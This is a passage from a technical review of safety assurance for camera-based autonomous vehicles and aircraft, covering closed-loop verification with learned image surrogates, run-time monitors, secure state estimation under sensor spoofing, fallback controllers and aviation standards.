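Noise in successive estimates can make a filter switch rapidly between two commands, which engineers call chatter. Suppose a car is close to the threshold distance at which it has to brake. An estimate slightly below the threshold triggers full braking, and the next one, slightly above it, releases the brakes. At 20 frames per second, this could happen ten times a second. The threshold falls as the car slows, so the car may stay close to it for much of the stop. Brakes that need 0.2 s to build up full force would never reach full force while the command is switching this fast. Chatter also wears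 the actuator, which reduces the braking force and lengthens the delay that the budget has to cover.

Averaging the last five distance estimates would reduce random scatter by more than half. But the average lags by two frames, so at 20 m/s it overstates the distance by 2 m. Correcting each older estimate for the distance travelled since it was made removes most of this lag. For braking, it is simpler to keep the brakes on until the estimate is well above the threshold, which does not lengthen the stopping distance. This is less suitable for steering, where holding a command too long can itself be dangerous.

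Daş and colleagues saw jittery behaviour near the safety boundary when the controller's preferred direction conflicted with the safe one. They changed the controller to aim in the safe direction, so the filter had only small corrections to make. Hwangbo and colleagues penalised abrupt changes of command during training. Their controllers worked for more than three months on a heavily used robot, even after the team fitted a drive with a spring three times stiffer. This is encouraging evidence that the controllers tolerate wear, but it doesn't provide a bound.

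### Sensor and actuator disturbances together

The combination of corrupted sensor data and actuator faults appears to be little tested. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides over 60 simulated tasks in which researchers can disturb a controller's observations, actions and environment. Gu, Shi and colleagues note that existing robust controllers typically address only one type of disturbance, and find that current learning methods often fall short even against a single type.

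Other studies test both sensor and actuator problems. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) adds noise to a simulated robot's 64 lidar readings, or replaces some of its commands with random ones, while it learns to navigate. Disturbing the commands harmed performance more than disturbing the readings at the same level, and at the 7.5% level the robot improved only marginally with either disturbance. *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots* (2026) tests a drone controller with sensor noise and latency together, but tests errors in the assumed motor response separately.

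Testing sensor and actuator problems separately can be misleading because they often have the same cause. If poor visibility and weak braking each affected one journey in 1,000 independently, they would coincide on one in a million. But heavy rain both blurs the camera's view and makes the road slippery, so they could coincide on nearly one in 1,000. A car that stops in time in fog on a dry road, and on a wet road in clear air, might still hit an obstacle in a rainstorm.

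## Checking the whole loop with a learned model of the sensor

Safety filters work during operation, but engineers also want to know before deployment whether the loop is safe from every possible starting state. The sensor q has no formula, so they replace it with a surrogate g, a network that generates images from the state.

Besides the state x, the surrogate takes a few extra numbers ℓ, the latents, which account for differences between images taken in the same state. The loop becomes

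$$x(k+1) = f\big(x(k),\; K(p(g(x(k), \ell(k)))),\; w(k)\big)$$

Every function here has a formula, so a computer can follow whole sets of states round the loop.

Katz and colleagues built their surrogate for the taxiing aircraft with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks together, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from recorded ones. The recordings were 10,000 flight-simulator images from a 200 m stretch of runway. Two latents represent whatever else differs between images from the same position and heading, such as how much of a centreline dash is in view. Latent values near the ends of their range produced images with artefacts, so the researchers narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8, which also narrowed the set of images their proof covers.

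With this surrogate, they proved that the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The proof covers every starting position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10°.

### One step of the verification

The verifier first divides the state space into cells. For the braking car, Cai and colleagues use a grid of 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. Take the cell with distances from 20.4 to 21.0 m and speeds from 9.9 to 10.2 m/s. One step works as follows:

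1. Bound the brightness of every pixel that the surrogate can produce for any state in the cell and any allowed latents. This gives a set of images.
2. Bound the network's output over those images, using the methods for single networks described earlier. Suppose the distance estimates lie between 19 and 22 m.
3. Bound the controller's commands over those estimates. Suppose they lie between 0.3 and 0.5.
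4. Put the extreme values into the equations of motion. The car is now between 19.89 and 20.51 m from the obstacle and travelling at 9.64 to 9.99 m/s.

The verifier then repeats the process from the new set. Each set it computes contains the reachable set, which is every state the car could be in at that time. If the verifier reaches a set where the car has stopped in every state, and the distance is above zero throughout that set and all earlier ones, every state in the original cell is safe.

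The computed sets are over-approximations, so they also contain states the car could never reach. If one of them touches the obstacle, the car may be able to hit it, or the overlap may come only from the loose bounds. Verifiers therefore simulate thousands of random runs from each cell and classify the cell as unsafe (or "falsified") if any run ends in a collision. A cell with neither a safety proof nor a collision remains unresolved.

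### Why the sets grow too large

In the example, the range of speeds grew from 0.30 to 0.35 m/s in a single step. Cai and colleagues distinguish two causes of such growth. First, the simplest method pairs the worst state in a cell with the worst command, even if the controller would never issue that command in that state. Second, after each step the method replaces the computed set with all the grid cells that the set touches.

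This rounding to the grid makes the analysis of the braking car too pessimistic to be useful. Suppose the car is almost 60 m from the obstacle and moving at no more than 0.3 m/s. Even without braking, it slows to 0.17 m/s within one step and moves at most 15 mm. But it may have crossed into the next cell, and the rounding then allows for any position in that cell and any speed up to 0.3 m/s. Repeated over many steps, this error makes it appear that the car could reach the obstacle without ever slowing down. When they analysed one step at a time, Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe.

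Their remedy is to unroll the loop. They join several passes into one large network and bound only the final state, so the verifier rounds to the grid less often. They proved 384 cells safe by unrolling two steps at a time, and 2,669 by unrolling three.

For the taxiing aircraft, the region around the centreline where the aircraft finally settles covered 661 cells with the original method. It shrank to 383 when the verifier tracked how the command depends on the state, and to 240 when it also unrolled two steps. This required a slow exact analysis of the network. The faster verifier α,β-CROWN failed because its first rough bounds on the steering angle went past 90°, where the tangent in the equations of motion is infinite. Going from one step to two raised the total computing time from 51 to 3,955 hours.

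Slowing the controller also made the braking car easier to verify. The share of cells left unresolved fell from 38.7% at 20 images per second to 7.4% at 10 and 3.5% at 5, because the car moves further between roundings. Meanwhile, the number of cells with simulated collisions rose from 3,463 to 3,521 and then 3,617, so choosing the design with the most proven cells would have meant choosing the one that brakes slightly worse.

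### Resolving the whole braking benchmark

Akinwande and colleagues resolved all 10,000 cells of the grayscale benchmark in September 2026, using the same GAN as Cai and colleagues. They simulated 5,000 runs from each cell, then tried several kinds of proof on the cells where the simulations found no collision.

Forward analysis follows each cell through time as in the four steps above, but without rounding to the grid. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier splits the cell, usually into at most 36 pieces. Smaller pieces produce smaller sets of images, which tighten the bounds. The cell is safe if every piece is safe. Unrolling comes next.

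Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes which states at some intermediate time could lead to it by the end of the run. The verifier then checks that the forward set at that time contains none of them. This avoids computing the forward set for the rest of the run, where it would keep getting looser.

Forward analysis proved 2,208 cells safe. Tuning the bounds and splitting added 551, and backward analysis added 3,774. Unrolling, which had made the earlier progress possible, added only three, and the researchers do not yet know why.

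| Surrogate | Images per second | Verified by | Safe | Unsafe | Unresolved | Computing hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale GAN | 20 | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | – |
| Grayscale GAN | 10 | Cai and colleagues | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 | 374 |
| Colour GAN | 10 | Cai and colleagues | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 | 3,609 |
| Grayscale GAN | 20 | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
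| Colour world model | 20 | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The number of unsafe cells is high partly because the grid includes many states from which no controller could stop the car in time. In about 32% of the state space, the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance under full braking. In the colour version, the researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells. They estimate that finishing the analysis would bring the total compute to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

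The grayscale proof took an average of six minutes per cell, which is practical for two state variables. At that rate, the 100 million cells needed to allow for a brake delay of 0.1 s would take about 10 million GPU-hours.

With more variables, it helps to split only the ones that matter. In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured where the looseness comes from in four small control problems. On average, the bounds on the surrogate and the controller network caused 67% to 78% of it, and the equations of motion caused the rest. The researchers therefore split the variable that most affects the commands in later frames.

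One of their tests simulates a braking car whose brake strength and basic deceleration are also uncertain. After 800 seconds, their rule left 56% of the starting set unresolved, compared with 61% for the next-best rule and 87% for a uniform grid. More than half the splits were on the two braking variables, which the camera images don't show. Allowing for uncertain brakes as well as camera images therefore makes the problem much harder, even for a simple car.

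### Latents that represent physical conditions

The complete grayscale result covers every image the GAN can produce when its four latents lie between −0.01 and 0.01. The latents have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which weather or lighting the proof includes.

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with what they call a stochastic world model. Its only latent is the altitude of the sun, from 0° to 90°. They rendered 13,056 frames in the CARLA driving simulator, recorded the sun's altitude for each, and trained the model to reproduce the frame from the state and the altitude. The state determines the layout of the scene, while the latent adjusts its appearance by rescaling and shifting each channel h of image features:

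$$h' = (1 + \gamma(\ell))\,h + \beta(\ell)$$

Here γ and β are linear functions of the latent. A verifier can bound this product. The whole model has fewer than 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million for the colour GAN.

The proof guarantees that, from any state in the 4,677 safe cells, the simulated car stops in time at every sun altitude from the horizon to directly overhead. The analysis lets the altitude change arbitrarily between frames, which is more cautious than necessary. An engineer can compare this range of disturbances with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is specified to work. If that domain includes fog, the proof is incomplete. Fog density could become a second latent, but the model would need training images with fog, and the larger set of images would be harder to verify.

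The proof also doesn't cover small pixel changes made by an attacker. In principle, the verifier could let every generated pixel vary by a further ±ε. Katz and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of variation in future work.

Geng and colleagues instead remove the latents, so their deterministic world model produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that latents without physical meaning enlarge the set of images for no benefit. Starting from the same states and using the same verifier, they computed sets between 2 and 637 times smaller than those obtained with a GAN.

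Their argument is convincing for latents that have no physical meaning. But their model always produces the same image in the same state, as an undisturbed sensor would, so a proof that uses it does not cover glare or changes in lighting. If sensor data may be corrupted, the model has to include more images for each state, and physical latents are a way to add the images that such disturbances would produce.

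### Networks without a state estimate

When a network turns images directly into commands, there is no estimate x̂, so engineers can't measure its error, calibrate a bound on it or write a perception contract for it. Surrogate verification still works, because it only needs the set of commands that a set of images can produce.

Geng and colleagues verify networks of this kind that balance a pole on a cart, drive a car up a hill, swing a pendulum or brake. Each network takes a 96×96 grayscale image as input and has only about 37,000 parameters, far fewer than published driving networks. Another drawback is that a failed proof is harder to diagnose, because these networks produce no intermediate distance estimate that could show whether the fault lies in perception or control.

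The type of layer also affects how much computation verification takes. Convolutional layers compute weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, which verifiers handle well. Attention layers, the main component of transformers, multiply image features together, and bounds on a product of two uncertain quantities are looser than bounds on a weighted sum.

Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks for estimating distance in the colour benchmark, giving the verifier 10 GPU-hours for each.

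| Network | Parameters | Cells proven safe | Mean distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Large, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The colour result in the earlier table used the convolutional network. The most accurate network needed by far the most computing resources to verify, so a designer who needs a proof may have to accept larger distance errors. With the original colour GAN at 20 images per second, the verification problem did not fit in an H100 graphics processor's memory.

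### Alternatives to a learned generator

The geometric method of Estornell and colleagues can replace the generator. For their simulated pendulum, cart and two-link arm, the computed sets are guaranteed to contain every state the simulated system can reach. The controllers map colour images of up to 100×100 pixels directly to commands. At that size, bounding the images for one time step took 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for the arm. The computed sets were useful for several steps but became looser over time. A street scene would be much harder to handle this way.

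*Abstract Rendering* (2025) may be better suited to real places because it represents a 3D scene with Gaussian splats, which are soft-edged coloured blobs that engineers can fit to photographs. It uses the splats to compute the lowest and highest value each pixel could take over a set of camera positions.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replace both the camera and the network with a single table of probabilities. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that guides aircraft along taxiways. Using 11,108 images with known true states, they counted how often the network reported each of three heading classes for each true class. For one class, it was correct in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%. A model-checking program combines the resulting probabilities with a simple model of the aircraft to compute the probability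 that the aircraft will ever leave the taxiway.

The size of the table doesn't depend on the size of the network or the image, so the method can handle TaxiNet's full 360×200-pixel colour images. The researchers also compute confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images. But the model draws the error at each step independently. The probability that the network misreads that class five times in a row is 0.36% if the errors are independent, but could be as high as 32.5% if it misreads the same stretch of taxiway every time.

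The table also describes only the mix of conditions in the recorded images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore builds a separate table for each environmental condition. Neither method covers attacks, because an attacker can choose the errors.

Lin and colleagues need no model of the images. They assume that the estimate is x̂ = x + e, where the error e can take any value within a stated range, and compute how close to failure the worst sequence of errors could bring the system. In discrete time, the calculation is

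$$V(x) = \min\Big\{c(x),\; \min_{e,\,w}\, V\big(f(x, K(x+e), w)\big)\Big\}$$

where c(x) is the current safety margin, as in the Hamilton–Jacobi formula for safety filters. That formula looked for the best possible command, while this one uses the command the actual controller would give. For a simple controller, such as the taxiing aircraft's steering law, Lin and colleagues can find the worst error exactly, and an unsafe result comes with the sequence of errors that causes it. For a neural controller, they bound the possible commands and assume the worst of them, which is more cautious. Engineers can also use the results to compare controller settings and pick the one with the largest safe set.

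The range for e can come from a certified δ plus a calibrated bound on the clean-input error, so this method can use the guarantees from earlier sections. It is more conservative than a good surrogate because it allows errors that the network would never make in a given state. It also requires a state estimate, so it can't verify a network that maps images directly to commands.

### From the surrogate to the camera

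The main objection to surrogate verification is that no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces, as Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge.

One of the generators that Katz and colleagues trained appeared to produce only images from positions between the dashes of the centreline, a common failure of GANs known as mode collapse. A proof based on that generator would not have covered the moments when a dash was in view. The researchers rejected it in favour of one that reproduced the dashes.

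They also proposed detecting such omissions by using a verification tool to find, for each recorded image, the most similar image the generator can produce. The distances between these pairs indicate how much of the recorded variety the generator covers. This helps in choosing between generators, but it can't reveal conditions missing from the recordings. Similar images can also produce different estimates, since small pixel changes were enough to steer the taxiing aircraft off the runway.

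Akinwande and colleagues compared surrogate images with 2,487 new simulator frames. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the typical pixel error was 0.19 for the grayscale GAN and 0.12 for the colour world model. The GAN reproduced the overall brightness but not the scene's structure. The only complete result for the braking car therefore depends on one of the less faithful surrogates.

In theory, a robustness margin could extend the proof to the real camera. If every real image were within ε of a generated one in each pixel, engineers could verify the loop for all images within ε of the generated ones. But typical errors are 0.12, so ε would probably have to be at least that large, which is about 30 times the change of 1/255 at which the best verifier already could not solve many small transformer problems.

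Measuring how the gap affects the vehicle's behaviour seems more promising. During training, Geng and colleagues penalise their surrogate when the controller responds differently to a generated image and the corresponding camera image. They then run the system from the same starting states with the camera and with the surrogate, and record the largest difference between each pair of paths. They use conformal prediction to turn these differences into a 95% bound, and widen the computed set of final states by that amount.

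For the pole on a cart, the bound, summed over the state variables, was 1.47 with a GAN, 0.11 with the deterministic model and 0.09 with the added penalty. Widening the sets to account for even the smallest bound reduced the share of successful starting cells that the method could certify from 85% to 13%. The share fell from 93% to 65% for the pendulum, and only from 96% to 94% for the car on the hill. The drop was largest for the pole because it is unstable, so a small difference in the image can quickly grow into a large difference in the path.

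The failures could all be in the same few cells, as with the conformal bounds on perception error. A revised version of the paper leaves out this step and describes the transfer to the real system as future work.

Engineers who have to record real runs for such a comparison could instead calibrate the network's error directly and use the result in Lin and colleagues' analysis. The surrogate is most useful for conditions between the recorded ones, such as a sun altitude of 37° when the recordings were at 30° and 45°, though this depends on how well it interpolates.

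In all these experiments, the "real" images also came from a simulator. Using a physical camera adds a second gap, between the simulator and the world, which none of the measurements above cover.

Failures found with a surrogate are easier to trust than proofs that rely on one, because engineers can recreate the situation in a better simulator or with a test vehicle. Akinwande and colleagues cite work in which failures found in world models also occurred in real systems. A proof covers infinitely many combinations of states and images, so test drives can't confirm it, although they can contradict it.

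## Detecting disturbances in operation and switching to a fallback

The guarantees described so far hold only within stated limits, such as a pixel change of at most ε. The vehicle can't check this limit directly, because it receives only the disturbed reading z̃ and not the clean reading z. A run-time monitor therefore looks for indirect signs of a disturbance. It calculates a test statistic for each frame and raises an alarm if the statistic passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more disturbances but also causes more false alarms.

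### Checks on the image

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

- The operating-conditions monitor uses other instruments to check that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the operational design domain. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway.
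- The image monitor performs out-of-distribution detection, which means looking for readings unlike the training data. It measures each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. It raises an alarm if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images, for instance in the outermost 1%.
- The network monitor records the range of values near the network's output for training images in which it found the runway correctly. It raises an alarm when a new image produces values outside those ranges.

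The network was wrong on 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images, by a strict standard for how closely it had to outline the runway. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how many of the wrong answers each monitor missed and how many of the correct ones it rejected.

| Monitor | Images | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Ordinary | 77% | 20% |
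| Image | Ordinary | 80% | 19% |
| Network | Ordinary | 80% | 8% |
| All three | Ordinary | 52% | 39% |
| Image | Light fog | 63% | 41% |
| Image | Dense fog | 4% | 94% |
| Network | Dense fog | 73% | 13% |
| Image | Medium frosted-glass blur | 85% | 22% |

On ordinary images, the operating-conditions and image monitors did little better than chance, since a monitor that rejected 20% of images at random would miss 80% of the wrong answers. With frosted-glass blur, the image monitor rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. In dense fog it rejected nearly everything, although the network was still right on 71% of the images. Those alarms indicate that the image is unusual rather than that the answer is wrong, though an engineer might still welcome them because this system's design domain excludes fog. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for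 use in safety-critical systems.

Image monitors are also a poor defence against small malicious changes. When Rober and colleagues tested the taxiing aircraft without their filter, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.021 steered it off the runway. Such an attack can't change an image's average brightness by more than 0.021.

### Checks against geometry and motion

A monitor can also test whether the network's outputs are physically possible. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in the image and predicts a standard deviation σ for each coordinate. A program finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the corners, calculates where the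 corners should then appear, and adds up the squared mismatches r:

$$T = \sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

The four corners give eight coordinates, and position and attitude account for six, which leaves two degrees of freedom. If the errors are normal and independent with the predicted σ, T exceeds a threshold t by chance with probability e^(−t/2). A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires a threshold of 13.8. (The printed algorithm rejects images for which the probability density of T is high, which would reject the consistent ones, but the text describes the test correctly.)

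The false-alarm rate is sensitive to σ. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggest increasing σ by about 20%. Without that correction, the rate would be about 8 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

The check was tested on a mistake the network had made, in which it placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. When the same error was introduced into all the validation images, the values of T were clearly separated from the normal ones. This test doesn't show how often the check misses smaller errors. The check misses errors that shift all the corners together. For example, if the camera has turned 2° on its mount, the corners still fit perfectly, but the estimated attitude is wrong by 2°.

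Other consistency checks compare each estimate with a prediction from the plant's motion. Suppose the braking car's distance estimates have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The difference between two estimates then has a standard deviation of 0.57 m, and a threshold of 1.9 m gives about one false alarm in 1,000 frames. If the camera freezes at 20 m/s, the estimate is 1 m too long after one frame and 2 m too long after two, so the monitor raises an alarm after 0.1 s. This works only if the monitor keeps predicting from an estimate made before the freeze. If it starts again from each new estimate, the gap stays at 1 m and never triggers an alarm.

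Even a well-designed check of this kind misses a false signal that follows the plant's motion. An attacker could make the obstacle appear 10 m too far away when it first comes into view, then reduce the apparent distance by 1 m per frame to match the car's speed. Detecting this requires another source of information.

### Checks against another sensor

In a design called Perception Simplex, a simple lidar program looks for obstacles that the learned perception system has missed. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, describe its guarantee. The program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

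$$y \ge kx + b$$

where k and b depend on the lidar and the program. If the program finds such an obstacle in the car's way and the learned system hasn't, the car brakes.

The line also limits the car's safe speed. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, the program is certain to detect an obstacle 0.4 m high only when it is within 20 m. The lidar in the researchers' simulation takes two scans a second, so the obstacle may go undetected for another half-second. With a brake delay of 0.1 s and the full deceleration from the braking example, the car can't safely exceed 13.7 m/s.

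Within these limits the miss rate is zero, but the original design brakes for obstacles anywhere in view, including those in other lanes. Bansal and colleagues reduce this unnecessary braking by using the learned system's lane estimates to decide which obstacles matter. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other. However, the guarantee covers only failures of obstacle detection. In their system a single network produces both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare could corrupt both at once. They also assume that obstacles don't move and that no sensor fails or delivers corrupted data.

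### Checks on the command

The safety filter of Rober and colleagues can also serve as a monitor. Its test statistic is the worst safety value the command could lead to from any state in the box of states the vehicle might be in, and its threshold is zero. If its assumptions hold, it never misses a dangerous command. It raises a false alarm whenever a command is safe from the true state but not from some other state in the box, so false alarms become more frequent as the box grows. But the filter calculates the box for disturbances no larger than ε, so it can't detect a larger one.

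### The cost of false alarms

At 20 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 frames means 72 false alarms an hour. If a dangerous disturbance occurs once in 100 hours, the monitor will raise 7,200 false alarms for every real one. The network monitor's 8% false-alarm rate would produce about 6,000 false alarms an hour.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. In the runway-corner check, doubling it to 27.6 reduces them to one per million frames, or one every 14 hours, but a mismatch must then be 41% larger to trigger an alarm.

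Another option is to raise an alarm only after three suspicious frames in a row. If wrong flags were independent from frame to frame, this would reduce false alarms to one in about 14,000 hours. In practice, whatever causes a wrong flag in one frame is often still there in the next. If each wrongly flagged frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another, there are still nine false alarms an hour.

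Waiting for three frames takes up to 0.15 s, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 3 m. Engineers have to include this distance when they calculate the stopping distance. The delay is longer if the monitor sometimes misses a bad frame. If it has an independent 80% chance of detecting each one, it needs 4.8 frames on average to make three detections in a row, and the car travels almost 5 m in that time.

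### Recovering the state from partly corrupted sensors

With enough sensors, a vehicle can work out its true state even if some are corrupted. This approach is called secure state estimation. Suppose three instruments measure the distance to an obstacle and read 12, 12 and 20 m. If at most one is corrupted, the two that agree must be right. With only two instruments, reading 12 and 20 m, the vehicle cannot tell which is wrong.

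More generally, suppose that up to s of the vehicle's p sensors may be corrupted in any way. The vehicle can recover its state if the system stays observable after removing any 2s sensors, meaning that the remaining readings and the commands together determine the state.

To see why this works, suppose the readings of some group of p − s sensors all fit a single path of the vehicle. At most s of these sensors are corrupted, so at least p − 2s are sound. The sound sensors alone are enough to determine the state, and their readings fit the path, so the path must be the true one. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves that the condition that any p − 2s sensors can determine the state is also necessary.

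If the system is guaranteed to stay observable with any s sensors removed, but not with more removed, state estimation may produce a list of plausible states instead of one. A controller can still be safe if it finds a command that is safe for all of them. For the car with two instruments, that means braking as if the obstacle were 12 m away.

Real sensors are never exact, so an attacker can hide small changes within the normal error. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) show in *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* that if each sufficient group of uncorrupted sensors can locate the state to within δ′, the plausible states lie within 4δ′ of the true state. If δ′ is 1 m, the controller may have to allow for an error of 4 m. The amount of calculation also grows quickly with the number of sensors. There are 10 groups to check for five sensors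 with two corrupted, but 15,504 for 20 sensors with five corrupted.

This method fails in fog because fog affects every camera. With all three cameras in fog, s is 3, and there aren't six cameras to remove. If the cameras use the same network, they may all overestimate the distance in the same way, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable. A fourth camera wouldn't help. *GURU* (2026) describes a similar problem in nuclear plants, where a software fault can affect every identical copy and the established defence is to use different designs. For a car, that could mean adding radar, which works much better than a camera in fog.

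### The secure safety filter

Tan and colleagues' secure safety filter, which is separate from their 2026 filter described earlier, combines secure state estimation with a barrier function. At each step, it:

1. estimates the state from every group of p − s sensors, using recent readings and commands;
2. discards groups whose readings don't fit the vehicle's motion;
3. calculates the present state for each remaining group;
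4. finds the command closest to the controller's that satisfies the barrier condition in all those states.

Tan and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to stay within 3 m of a line and had five measurements of its position and heading. The attacker replaced two of the measurements with those of an imaginary vehicle that started with a different heading and obeyed the same equations of motion. A remote controller that used only those two measurements detected nothing abnormal while the real vehicle left the permitted band. The filter, which used all five measurements, kept the vehicle within the band.

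*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of its filter on a real quadcopter, which had to stay inside a 6 × 6 m square. The drone had two readings of each position and velocity coordinate, and an attacker altered one of the position readings. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square when the attacker fixed the reading at 2.5 m, scaled it to a quarter of its value or added 1.5 m, but random noise didn't drive it out. The secure filter brought the drone back to safety and let it continue its route, although the drone flew more cautiously on one side under the 1.5 m shift.

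When two position readings disagree, the filter can't always identify the true state, so there may be no command that is safe for every plausible state. If there is none, the filter commands zero velocity, which makes the drone hover.

The flight test was easier to handle than a real attack in two ways. The second set of readings was a software copy of the first, so the experiment didn't include the normal disagreement between independent sensors. The attack also changed only the data that reached the navigation software, so the flight controller still had clean data for hovering. It might not have clean data if someone spoofed the satellite signal itself.

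### Widening the safety margin

An alarm forces a choice between trusting the estimate and rejecting it. *ATOM-CBF* instead increases the filter's safety margin as the readings become less familiar. In simplified form, the margin is

$$\text{margin} = \varphi \times \text{uncertainty score}$$

where φ is the largest ratio of error to uncertainty score on calibration data (unrelated to the loop sensitivity φ). The method leaves out calibration readings with unusual scores, because a tiny score with an ordinary error would make φ enormous.

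The paper compares two ways to calculate the score. An ensemble measures how much five separately trained networks disagree. SCOD uses a single network and compares its sensitivity to the new reading with its sensitivity to the training data. In one experiment with SCOD, the margin for distance was about 0.16 m for a typical familiar reading and 0.39 m for an unfamiliar one.

In that experiment, a simulated car learned to locate small round obstacles with lidar, then had to drive past much larger squares, triangles and stars. Each result comes from 1,000 runs.

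| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| ATOM-CBF with an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble was slightly better at telling unfamiliar readings from familiar ones, but its scores rose so sharply that the car often didn't move. SCOD's margin, by contrast, covered the true distance error in only 21% of time steps, so the lack of collisions doesn't show that the margin reliably bounds the error.

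A second experiment tested a four-legged robot in simulated fog. With either uncertainty score, collisions fell from 97% to zero in 100 runs. The robot had no destination, so the test doesn't show whether it could do anything useful while staying safe. *ATOM-CBF* offers no formal guarantee for unfamiliar readings, and an attack that changes the estimate without raising the uncertainty score would not widen the margin.

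### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance, also known as the Simplex architecture, uses a monitor and a switch to hand control to a simpler trusted controller when the learned system can't be trusted. Engineers originally used it to try out new controllers safely on critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). As with a safety filter, the learned controller can be as complicated as necessary.

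The system must switch to the trusted fallback controller while that controller can still keep the vehicle safe. If the fallback is full braking, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s must switch to it more than 20 m before an obstacle. If the fallback works from only a few states, the system must switch early and often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, therefore let a mobile robot switch between several trusted controllers, which gives the learned controller more freedom. The robot remained safe when they injected faults.

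The switch also needs a rule for returning control from the fallback. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), control returns only once the system is safe and stable. Without some extra margin, the vehicle could alternate between the two controllers, as with the chattering brakes described earlier.

ASTM F3269, an industry standard practice published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes run-time assurance for aircraft functions that are too complex to verify by conventional means. It covers the monitor, the switch and one or more recovery functions, but the designer has to choose the thresholds and show that each recovery function works. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report that assessed run-time assurance and other methods, concludes that assurance and certification still need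 significant advances.

### What the fallback can sense

Switching to a trusted controller doesn't help if that controller relies on the same corrupted camera. It needs to use a separate sensor, such as lidar or radar, or perform a manoeuvre that requires little information about the surroundings.

A car that loses its camera can use its wheel sensors and gyroscopes to follow the last reliable estimate of the lane for a short time. If its estimated heading relative to the lane is off by 1°, the car drifts 0.44 m sideways while braking fully from 20 m/s to a stop. Slowing gently at 2 m/s² gives drivers behind more time to react, but the car travels 100 m and ends up 1.75 m to the side, which could put it in the next lane. It also can't see any new obstacle in those 100 m.

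Stopping may itself be dangerous, for example on a level crossing or on a motorway in fog, where the driver behind may not see the car in time. The car may then need to continue slowly to a safer place, which requires a second sensor good enough to steer by.

An aircraft about to land can't stop, so its fallback is usually to climb away and try again, using instruments that measure altitude, airspeed and attitude without a camera. This is a routine manoeuvre, but it uses fuel and brings the aircraft back into traffic. With a monitor that rejects 8% of correct images, aborting the landing at the first alarm would abandon many safe approaches.

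## What safety standards ask of such a system

Before an aircraft that uses a camera to land can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to convince a regulator that the network, the monitor and the fallback are safe enough together. Carmakers and machine builders face similar demands, partly from law and partly from standards. Regulations are binding, while standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, although a manufacturer that ignores a standard may have to justify this after an accident. Technical reports and concept papers provide only information and advice. Standards bodies such as ISO, IEC, SAE and EUROCAE sell most of their documents and make only a preview free, usually the scope, contents list and definitions.

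None of the documents described here sets a numerical limit on δ, the distance a disturbance may move an estimate. The manufacturer has to state which disturbances it expects, choose a limit and justify it.

### Why tracing code to requirements works badly

Conventional airborne software follows DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), and aviation authorities accept compliance with this standard as evidence of sound development. Engineers write down what the system must do, break each requirement into more detailed ones, and write code for each of those. They must be able to trace the code to requirements and every requirement to a test. For software whose failure would have serious effects, they also measure how much of the code the tests run.

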